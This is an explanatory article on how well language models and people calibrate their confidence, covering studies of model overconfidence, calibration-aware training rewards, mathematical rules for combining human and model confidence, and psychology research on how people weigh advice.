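When people were completely sure, they were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. For every 10-point drop in confidence, accuracy fell by about 5 points for people but by about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1. So if a model is right 80% of the time when it states 100% confidence, it may be right only 55% of the time when it states 90%. A user would probably take 90% as strong assurance, even though the answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Recalibration could correct much of this.

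Xu and colleagues reduced overconfidence by asking models how many of ten questions they could answer and then, in a separate prompt, asking for the answers. Compared with asking for answers and confidence together, this cut average expected calibration error (ECE) from 23 to 13 points for GPT-4o and from 33 to 14 for Claude 3 Sonnet. (These averages come from the results for each subject, because the paper's column of averages swaps the two models.) On easier material the method could make calibration worse. Claude 3 Sonnet's ECE on college biology, for example, rose from 4 to 17 points. Users also can't work out which answers to check from a single estimate for ten questions.

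### Confidence in its own answers

Models also give different confidence to the same answer depending on who seems to have written it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. They placed an answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

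The table shows how much larger the errors were when the answer appeared as the model's own.

| How the model gave its confidence | ECE, six open models | Brier score, six open models | ECE, GPT-5.2 | Brier score, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | +0.098 | +0.088 | +0.077 | +0.042 |
| Percentage | +0.179 | +0.195 | +0.087 | +0.047 |
| Phrase | +0.261 | +0.252 | +0.113 | +0.095 |

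All the differences for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant except the first two Brier differences. The six open models' average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for "own" answers, depending on the method.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. The result also counts against sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, as the main influence on confidence here, because it would make models more confident in the user's answers.

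In this test, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, regardless of which it would have chosen, so three-quarters of the "own" answers were wrong. This makes the effect on ECE larger than it might be for answers a model would really give. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%, but for "own" answers they added up to between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method. The bias also appeared on maths problems and open-ended questions, where average ECE was 0.06 to 0.18 higher for "own" answers.

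This suggests an easy way to reduce the overconfidence: paste the model's answer into a new message as if the user had written it, then ask for a confidence. Some overconfidence would remain, since totals for user-presented answers were still above 100%.

### How training raises confidence

Developers train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant, partly by training it on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

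Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe two ways that training on human preferences can raise a model's confidence. Leng and colleagues found that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct, which teaches the assistant to sound sure. Xiao and colleagues describe "preference collapse", in which the assistant learns to ignore alternatives to the preferred answer. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%. If raters usually prefer A, training can push A towards 100% even though the evidence for it is no stronger.

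In the six open models, the training that turned base models into assistants raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities by 13 points. Stated percentages also became less well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.39 in the base models and 0.61 in the assistants in their usual chat format. These comparisons cannot show how much of the increase in calibration error came from training on human preferences, because the assistants were also trained to imitate example replies.

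Reasoning models usually go through a further stage of training, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward does not depend on how sure the model was, so a lucky guess receives as much as a well-founded answer.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this reward so that confidence counts as well. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

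reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score for that answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns only 0.20. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

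Some proper scoring rules would not work here. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, the same 60% answer would earn an average of −0.07 even with perfectly calibrated confidence. The model could earn 0 instead by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, so it would have an incentive to answer incorrectly.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on more HotpotQA questions and six other datasets.

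| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward almost eliminated miscalibration on the training task, with little loss of accuracy. It also raised the AUC, which simple recalibration cannot do. In a separate experiment on maths, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. But on unfamiliar questions, the trained model's confidence was still off by 21 points on average. Good calibration on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another.

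*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after calibration training, models use only a few confidence values and give the same ones to right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this training uses only the confidence values the model already produces. If a model never states 40%, training can't reinforce that value, even when it would have earned a better reward.

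*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* introduces CREDO, a method that does not rely on the model writing its confidence as a number. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration than rival methods on maths and coding. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps written confidence but also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

### Do newer models know their own limits?

More capable models are not always better at predicting their own success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested whether models could predict which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models tended to predict better, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. All the models stayed overconfident after repeated failures, although some, particularly Claude models, became much less so.

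Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question. When one model said yes and another said no, the model that said yes was barely more likely to do better, and this small advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences in overall accuracy. On factual questions, the models seemed to share a rough estimate of which questions are hard for language models in general, and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

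Moran and Whiting used yes-or-no predictions, mostly made before the model had answered, so a percentage attached to a finished answer may be more informative. Still, their result suggests that a disagreement between two models shouldn't be settled by asking which one is more confident. Models released since these tests may be calibrated differently and need to be tested themselves.

### Do models show a Dunning-Kruger pattern?

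Several papers claim that weaker models overrate themselves most, as low-scoring people do. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) bases this claim on four models that each answered 6,000 questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 10.6 points |
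| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.0 points |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.4 points |

Simple arithmetic explains most of this pattern. If every model stated 96% confidence on every question, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be overconfident by 15 percentage points and Kimi K2 by 73, even though neither model's confidence would help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Sun and colleagues also found similar confidence in models with very different accuracy.

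Kimi K2's score of 6.6% is also suspect, because random guessing would give 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. The scoring program probably failed to recognise many of the model's correct answers. The reported spread of confidence is also wrong. For two of the models, it is larger than is possible for ratings between 0 and 100 with the same average.

A scoring error of this kind undermined a related finding. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) first reported that among four small models, the less accurate ones had more informative confidence. Cacioli then found that the scoring program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it failed on answers given in long sentences. Correcting the error weakened the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness from −1.00 to −0.80 on one set of questions and eliminated it on the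 other.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on questions about 37 programming languages. It reports more overconfidence in weaker models and in rarer languages. However, its main correlations between "overestimation" and performance are positive, which would normally mean that stronger performers overestimate more. Its measure of overestimation is also unusual, because it compares two kinds of confidence rather than confidence with accuracy. The paper acknowledges that the effect may be purely statistical.

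*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) found that weaker models overrated their own work, while GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated theirs lower than other models did. GPT-5.1's ratings of its own work almost matched those of human experts, and seemed low because the other models rated that work too highly.

Qazi (2025) provides the strongest version of the claim, finding that smaller models were both less accurate and more confident than larger ones on fact-checking tasks. Near-constant confidence cannot explain this result. It is also more extreme than the human pattern, in which low scorers still rate themselves below high scorers. But models of different sizes can also differ in training, so low skill may not be the cause of the smaller models' higher confidence.

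The claims about models have not passed the tests used to check the claim about people. Luck matters less for models, because accuracy measured on 6,000 questions is usually within about one percentage point of its true value. The bigger problem, as with people, is that confidence tracks accuracy poorly. Four or six models are also far too few for the tests of scatter and curvature that psychologists used on people.

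A better test is whether weaker models have lower metacognitive sensitivity, and the little evidence available does not suggest that they do. In Ghosh and Panday's data, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.10 for Kimi K2 and 0.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model. In Cacioli's corrected results, the most accurate of the four models had the least informative token probabilities on one set of questions and the second least informative on the other.

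## How should two flawed confidence judgements be combined?

When a person and a model disagree, following the more confident one can be a mistake if either is miscalibrated. Probability theory gives an exact way to combine their confidence figures. It also shows when errors in the two figures cancel, when they add up, and how correcting only one figure can make decisions worse.

### Adding and subtracting log-odds

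Suppose Tom and a model each judge whether an insurance claim is fraudulent. Let p be the probability that Tom is right and q the probability that the model is right. Assume their errors are independent, so Tom is as likely to be wrong on claims the model gets right as on claims it gets wrong.

If they agree, either both are right, with probability pq, or both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The odds that their shared answer is right are therefore

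odds = p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q)

If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The model is right and Tom wrong with probability q(1 − p), and the reverse has probability p(1 − q), so the odds in favour of the model's answer are

odds = q/(1 − q) ÷ p/(1 − p)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and the division into subtraction. If L(p) stands for the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), then

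- when they agree, the log-odds of the shared answer are L(p) + L(q);
- when they disagree, the log-odds of the model's answer are L(q) − L(p).

A confidence of 50% has log-odds of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. *Asynchrony rescues statistically optimal group decisions from information cascades through emergent leaders* applies the same rule to groups and calls it "naive" because it ignores correlations between the members' judgements.

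The rule also needs a correction when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose Tom is right on 60% of claims and the model on 75%, whether the claims are fraudulent or honest. If half of all claims are fraudulent, a claim that both flag is fraudulent 82% of the time. If only one claim in ten is fraudulent, the figure drops to 33%. If Tom and the model have both already allowed for the base rate in their stated confidence, the sum counts it twice, so it must be subtracted once. For example, when fraud has a base rate of 10% and two independent judges each put a claim at 50%, the correct combined figure is 90%, because each has found evidence strong enough to raise 10% to 50%. The examples below assume that both answers are equally common.

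### The cost of correcting one side

Suppose Tom is right 60% of the time but always states 80% confidence, and the model is right 75% of the time but always outputs 90% confidence.

| | Stated confidence | Log-odds | Accuracy | Log-odds | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 80% | 1.39 | 60% | 0.41 | +0.98 |
| Model | 90% | 2.20 | 75% | 1.10 | +1.10 |

When the human and the model agree, their errors add up to 2.08. Their stated figures imply 97% confidence in the shared answer, but it is right only 82% of the time. When they disagree, the combined error is the difference between the two, only 0.12, and the figures imply 69% confidence in the model's answer, very close to the true 67%. Combining two overconfident judgements can therefore give nearly accurate confidence when they disagree but far too much when they agree.

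Suppose someone corrects the model's overconfidence, so that it now states 75%. Tom still states 80%, so the pair uses his answer whenever he and the model disagree, although he is right in only a third of those cases. The pair's accuracy drops from 75% to 60%, the same as Tom's alone.

| Confidence figures used | Implied confidence when they agree (truth: 82%) | Implied confidence when they disagree | Truth when they disagree | Accuracy of the pair |
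|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom 80%, model 90% (as stated) | 97% | 69% for the model | 67% | 75% |
| Tom 80%, model 75% (only the model corrected) | 92% | 57% for Tom | 33% | 60% |
| Tom 60%, model 90% (only Tom corrected) | 93% | 86% for the model | 67% | 75% |
| Tom 60%, model 75% (both corrected) | 82% | 67% for the model | 67% | 75% |
| Tom 80%, model 60% (underconfident model) | 86% | 73% for Tom | 33% | 60% |

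In the last row, the model is still right 75% of the time, but its stated confidence is only 60%. Tom's overconfidence and the model's underconfidence now nearly cancel when Tom and the model agree, but add up when they disagree. This is worse than the reverse, because only disagreements affect which answer the pair chooses.

Errors can still be expensive when Tom and the model agree. If the insurer rejects any claim with a combined 95% probability of fraud without investigating it, and investigates the rest, nearly one in five of the claims that Tom and the overconfident model reject will be legitimate.

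Correcting Tom alone does no damage to accuracy here, because the model was the better judge and stays ahead. The danger lies in lowering the better judge's confidence below the other's inflated figure. A developer who improves a model's calibration may do exactly that to overconfident users, if they follow whichever side is surer. (How people really weigh the two is a separate question.)

### Why sensitivity matters more than average bias

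No row of the table beats 75%, the model's accuracy on its own. Neither party's confidence ever varies, so the best policy is to always follow the more accurate one. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a more general result by Peng and colleagues that a fixed rule using only the two parties' overall accuracies cannot, in general, make the pair more accurate than its better member. To do better, the pair needs some way to tell who is likely to be wrong in each case.

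Tom's colleague Priya is right 90% of the time on half her claims, perhaps the motor claims she knows best, and 50% of the time on the rest. Her overall accuracy is 70%, so the model, which is right 75% of the time on both halves, is the better judge overall. But a pair that followed Priya on the first half and the model on the second would be right 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 75% = 82.5% of the time. Whether the pair can do this depends on how well Priya's confidence distinguishes the two halves. In the table, the model states 75% confidence.

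| Priya's confidence on her good half and on the rest | Rule | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | Follow the surer party | 82.5% |
| 90% and 80% | Follow the surer party | 70% |
| 90% and 80% | Follow Priya only when she is above 85% | 82.5% |
| 70% and 70% | Follow the surer party | 75% |

If Priya reports 90% confidence in some cases and 80% in others, she is overconfident by 15 points on average, and taking her reports at face value leads to worse decisions. Moving the threshold to 85% recovers the whole gain. If she reports 70% every time, she is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can recover any of the gain because her reports don't distinguish one case from another.

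Where a record exists, regression can make the adjustment. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) treats each party's confidence as positive for the option it chose and negative for the other, then fits a weight for each party. If an accurate party's confidence is badly off, the method can also shrink its ratings towards a constant, so that its answer counts about the same however confident it is. This extra step made no significant difference on the paper's two tasks.

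The same logic applies to the model's confidence, and Li and Steyvers worked out how much it is worth. In the simpler version of their theory, an ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly when to switch to the model's answer, is right with a constant probability c on her own. Her final accuracy is

c × [θ Φ(r) + (1 − θ) Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

Here θ is the model's accuracy, d is the difference between its average confidence when right and when wrong, measured in standard deviations on the log-odds scale, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r = (L(c) − L(θ))/d − d/2. The first part covers the cases where she keeps her own answer, and the second covers the cases where she follows the model and it is right.

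Li and Steyvers then tested the idea on 110 people, who watched coloured dots drift down a screen for three seconds and judged which of four colours was most common. After answering, they saw a model's answer and confidence and could change their minds. Each person worked with one of five simulated models. The last column below shows the formula's result for each group's average starting accuracy.

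| Model's accuracy | Model's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People reached 78% accuracy with the model that was right only 55% of the time, compared with 67% with the model that was right 66% of the time but had uninformative confidence. They also came surprisingly close to the ideal accuracy given by the formula.

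Their conditions were favourable, though. They saw the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn how much to trust the model's confidence. An AUC of 0.99 is also far higher than language models usually achieve. The model that Damani and colleagues trained for calibration reached 0.69 on familiar questions, so the realistic benefit is closer to that in the second row than the fifth.

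Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that an AI system should report its metacognitive sensitivity alongside its accuracy and its confidence in each answer. Their article contains no experiment, and they concede that researchers still have to test whether such a report helps people more than a plain accuracy figure would.

### Pairs of people who share their confidence

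The best-known evidence on combining confidence comes from pairs of people. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays, each with six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast, and each person said which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer.

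Bahrami and colleagues compared four accounts of what the partners pass to each other:

- They share only their answers and settle disagreements as if by a coin flip.
- They share only their answers but learn from feedback who is better, and follow that person.
- They share their confidence.
- They share the full evidence, meaning both what they saw and how reliable their eyesight is.

Each account predicts how sensitive the pair will be to small differences in contrast. In the confidence account, which *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* sets out step by step, a person gets a noisy impression x of the true difference C, with noise of standard deviation σ. Her sensitivity s is proportional to 1/σ, and her confidence depends on the ratio x/σ. Adding the partners' ratios gives a signal of C/σ₁ + C/σ₂ with noise of √2, so

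sensitivity of the pair = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

Two equally good partners should be 41% more sensitive together than either is alone. If one is half as sensitive as the other, the pair should be only 6% more sensitive than the better partner. If the weaker partner's sensitivity is less than √2 − 1 (about 0.41) times the better partner's, the pair should do worse than the better partner alone. If the partners share their full evidence, the pair's sensitivity is √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are their individual sensitivities, so the pair never does worse than the better partner.

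The results matched the confidence account. In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had similar ability did better than their better members. Bahrami and colleagues then secretly added noise to one partner's display on some trials. The advantage disappeared, and most pairs with a ratio below 0.4 did worse than their better member. Two more experiments separated the effects of talking and feedback. Pairs who saw only each other's answers gained nothing, even with feedback, while pairs who talked but never learned the right answer still gained.

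Adding the ratios x/σ fails with unequal partners because someone who is guessing can still feel sure. If she can barely see the target, x is nearly all noise, but dividing noise by its own standard deviation still often gives a sizeable number, and her partner gives that confidence full weight. Under the log-odds rule, a calibrated partner with no information reports 50%, which adds nothing to the sum. If each ratio were first multiplied by the person's sensitivity, the sum would match the full-evidence formula and the pair would never do worse than its better member.

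The threshold of 0.4 applies to one way of sharing confidence. A person need not ignore a much better or much worse model if both sides' confidence has been rescaled to match their track records. Bahrami and colleagues' participants could not do this because nobody told them about the added noise.

### When both make the same mistakes

Pairs may not need to talk to benefit from combining their judgements. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had 38 people do the same visual task alone, matched them into 19 virtual pairs of similar accuracy, and took the more confident partner's answer on every trial. The combined answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better partner, and the gain appeared in 18 of the 19 pairs. Koriat first put everyone's confidence ratings on a common scale so that habitually confident people did not dominate, but unadjusted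 ratings gave the same pattern.

The result reversed when most people got the question wrong. Koriat used pairs of lines and shapes chosen so that the longer or larger one often looked shorter or smaller. On these misleading items, the better partner was right 26.6% of the time, the more confident partner 19.9%, and the less confident partner 31.9%. The same happens with general-knowledge questions. Many people are confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and those who choose Canberra tend to be less sure.

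Koriat's explanation is that people are more confident when the cues that come to mind consistently favour one answer. People share most of these cues, so their confidence tracks what most people would answer, which is usually but not always correct. Recalibrating someone's confidence using their overall record can't fix this, because the items that mislead most people look like any others. If such items are rare, someone who can't identify them still does best to follow the more confident partner.

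Discussion may not help either. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015), real pairs discussed similar items. Their accuracy improved on the ordinary items, but on the misleading ones they did even worse than if they had followed the rule of taking the surer partner's answer, and they became more confident in their shared mistakes. However, the tasks offered little basis for argument. Koriat acknowledges work by Trouche and colleagues on reasoning problems, where people often accepted a good argument however sure they had been. Koriat also cites *Does interaction matter?*, in which pairs judging images did better by talking than the surer-partner rule predicts.

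Shared mistakes break the independence assumption behind the log-odds rule. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the adjustment. If the two parties have error rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors correlate at ρ, then

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂))

If Tom and the model made errors independently, at rates of 0.40 and 0.25, both would be wrong on 10% of claims and they would disagree on 45%. With a correlation of 0.35 between their errors, both are wrong on about 17% and they disagree on only 30%. The model is then right about 75% of the time whether Tom agrees with it or not, so the insurer learns nothing from his agreement. The log-odds rule would still give their shared answers an 82% chance of being right, even if both parties' confidence were fully corrected. At higher correlations, the model's answer is slightly less likely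 to be right when Tom agrees with it than it is overall.

Errors can also be correlated because the person and the model find the same cases hard, which removes the gain that sensitivity offers. Suppose the model, like Priya, is right on 90% of her good half but only 60% of the rest, so its average is still 75%. Following the better party on each half now gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60%, or 75%. Priya's well-informed confidence therefore adds nothing, even though the correlation between their errors is only about 0.15.

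How often people and models fail on the same cases varies by task. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, people and language models had to tell the real outcome of a neuroscience study from an altered one, and they made errors on different items. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found almost no overlap in errors on one dataset, Hidden Agenda. But on most of its datasets, cases where only the AI was right far outnumbered cases where only the person was right. In such a setting, a person's confidence has to be very selective to be useful, because overruling the model is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one.

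### When calibrated confidence still misleads

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a person may still not make the best decisions when the model is perfectly calibrated and her own confidence rises with the true probability of the outcome. They assume, reasonably, that if she would act at given levels of her own and the model's confidence, she would also act if either level were higher.

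An invented example shows how such a person can go wrong. A radiologist sorts scans into two groups, those she thinks are less likely to show a tumour and those she thinks are more likely to. The model gives each scan either a 40% or a 60% probability of a tumour. All four combinations are equally common, and the table shows how many scans in each contain a tumour.

| | Model gives 40% | Model gives 60% |
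|---|---|---|
| Radiologist: less likely | 10% | 80% |
| Radiologist: more likely | 70% | 40% |
| All scans | 40% | 60% |

The bottom row shows that the model is perfectly calibrated. The radiologist's judgement is informative too, since tumours appear in 45% of her "less likely" scans and 55% of the others. But when she is worried, a higher figure from the model means a tumour is *less* likely. This could happen if the model mistakes the clips left by earlier biopsies for tumours, and she already worries about most patients with clips.

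The best policy treats the 80% and 70% groups as having tumours and the other two as clear, and is right 75% of the time. Under a sensible-looking policy, if the radiologist acts on a figure of 60% when she is unworried, she will also act on it when she is worried, so no such policy is right more than 70% of the time. The log-odds rule would mislead her for the same reason, since it always treats a higher figure from the model as stronger evidence.

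Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human-alignment. The model's confidence is aligned with the person's if the true probability never falls when both confidences rise or stay the same. Perfect alignment guarantees that some sensible policy is also the best one. If the true probability can fall by up to a small amount α, and accuracy is all that matters, some sensible policy comes within 2.5α of the best. (The formal definition also lets a small share of cases break the condition.)

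One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the model separately at each level of the person's confidence, a version of what computer scientists call multicalibration. In the example, the model would show 10% or 80% when the radiologist was unworried and 70% or 40% when she was worried. She could then follow its figure. This doesn't require assuming that their errors are independent, because the figures already account for how the two judgements are related. However, the model needs her confidence as an input before it displays its own, and calibrating it requires enough past cases at every level of her confidence.

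The theorem proves that such cases exist but not that they are common. To look for them, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed about 15,000 judgements by 471 Americans on four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes from census data. On every task, people raised their confidence in a "yes" more when the model's confidence was higher, as the theory assumes. The city task was the only one on which the model's confidence was almost perfectly aligned, and the only one on which people with the model's advice outperformed the model alone.

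That fits the theory, but there were only four tasks, and the details fit less well. Alignment was worst on the census task, yet people advised by the model nearly matched it there, scoring 79.9% against its 80.0% on a scale where 100% means that confidence perfectly separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. On the paintings task, where violations of alignment were much milder, they fell further behind, at 82.0% against 86.7%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez caution that comparing tasks can't show that better alignment would improve decisions on any one of them.

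## How do people weigh their own confidence against an adviser's?

People usually stay closer to their own first answer than to the adviser's, even when the adviser is just as accurate as they are. They also judge an adviser partly by how sure it seems, and they don't adjust how much they rely on it enough when it is clearly better or worse than they are. Psychologists found most of this in studies of human advisers, but people behave similarly with AI advisers.

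### Measuring the weight of advice

In judge-adviser experiments with numerical answers, researchers can calculate how far the person answering (the judge) moves towards the adviser:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (adviser's answer − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, 0.5 means she moved halfway towards it, and 1 means she adopted it. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked undergraduates for the dates of historical events. In the sample question, a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and an adviser says 1830. If the student then settles on 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years towards the adviser, a weight of 0.27.

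The average weight in Yaniv's first study, with 30 students, was also 0.27. The advice was other students' guesses, picked at random, so it was about as good as their own, and moving halfway would have been a sensible default. The canal opened in 1869, so the student's guess was off by 36 years and the adviser's by 39, but the midpoint was off by less than two. Averaging works this well only when the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. When both are too early or both too late, the midpoint's error is the average of the two errors, which is still no worse than picking one guess at random.

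These students gave good advice too little weight, but this added little to their error. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45 after they saw the advice. Yaniv calculated in hindsight that the best average weight on advice would have been 0.44, which was 0.17 higher than the students' average. Adding 0.17 to the weight used in every answer would have cut the remaining error by only 3% to 6%. Most of the benefit came from giving some weight to a second opinion. Underweighting advice does more harm when the adviser is much better than the judge.

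*Seeking advice* describes this underweighting, known as egocentric discounting, as the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from about 17,000 people and found that they gave advice an average weight of 0.39, where 0.5 would count it equally with their own opinion. The results showed signs of publication bias, so the true average may be lower. The description of the adviser mattered most. People gave a weight of 0.32 to advisers whose description suggested low quality, 0.37 to those described neutrally and 0.48 to those who sounded like experts.

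The average weight people give to advice can hide what they do on each question. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people tend either to choose one of the two estimates or to average them, and that averaging was more effective. Someone who ignores the adviser on seven of ten questions and copies it on the other three gives the advice an average weight of 0.3 but never averages the two estimates.

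People may also discount advice more when it is further from their own answer. In Yaniv's second study, the more knowledgeable students gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice a weight of 0.17. Less knowledgeable students showed no clear trend. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a machine adviser. Its 89 participants estimated the proportions of two colours in a display, saw the machine's estimate and answered again. Some trusted distant recommendations less and others trusted them more, but the most common strategy was to take a simple average regardless of distance.

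### Why people discount advice

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the adviser's. The student may remember reading about the canal in a novel set around 1900, but sees only the adviser's answer of 1830. If this explanation is right, people who know more should discount advice more, because they can recall more support for their own view. In the first study, the more knowledgeable half of the students did discount it more, giving advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half.

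This evidence is not decisive, because knowledgeable people *should* discount advice more. The better half were off by 46 years on average in their first guesses, slightly less than the advisers' 50. The weaker half were off by 66 years, so they had good reason to give the adviser more than half the weight.

The main rival explanation is that people believe they are better judges than the adviser. Yaniv doubted this because it does not readily explain why less knowledgeable people take more advice. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* compared the two explanations and found neither adequate. Its participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy in both cases.

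Discounting advice may also be a reasonable habit that people bring into the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but that trusting others too readily can be very harmful elsewhere. A salesperson, for example, may have a motive to deceive that an adviser in an experiment usually lacks.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

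When people know little else about an adviser, they tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, call this the confidence heuristic. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and think that adviser knew more. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct calls the students thought each had made.

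This preference can reverse when a confident adviser makes a mistake. In one experiment from *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007; summarised by the British Psychological Society), people first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people trust confidence by default but stop relying on it once they have evidence of someone's calibration.

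It makes sense that one confident mistake damages a person's credibility so much. Suppose a witness says she is 90% sure of each statement, and a juror thinks it equally likely that she is right 90% of the time or only 60%. She would make four times as many mistakes if she were right only 60% of the time, so one mistake makes the odds 4 to 1 that she is overconfident. Each correct statement shifts the odds back by a factor of only 1.5, so even three would not fully make up for the mistake. A mistake does less damage to someone who claims to be only 60% sure, because the juror already expects her to be wrong fairly often.

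The same arithmetic may explain part of Yaniv and Kleinberger's (2000) finding, in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. But people can correct for an adviser's overconfidence only if they find out about its mistakes, and a user who never checks a chatbot's answers can judge them only by how confident it sounds.

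### Treating unequal partners as equals

People who decide together often make a different error: they weigh their own and their partner's opinions nearly equally, however much they differ in ability. Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) found this equality bias in pairs in Denmark, Iran and China who made joint decisions on a perceptual task. It persisted even when partners were told about the difference in ability or could earn money for joint accuracy. As a result, the better partner listens too much and the weaker one too little.

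*Making better decisions in groups* suggests that equal weighting may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for a difficult decision. Equal weighting harms joint decisions most when abilities differ widely, as they did in Bahrami and colleagues' least successful pairs.

Equality bias implies a weight near 0.5 on the other person's opinion, while egocentric discounting implies a weight of 0.3 to 0.4. The social setting may explain some of the difference. Mahmoodi and colleagues studied partners making a joint decision, whereas in 111 of the 129 samples that Bailey and colleagues reviewed, judges dealt with their advisers through a computer. A judge working alone can ignore advice without offending anyone. In both errors, people adjust too little for differences in ability.

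### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

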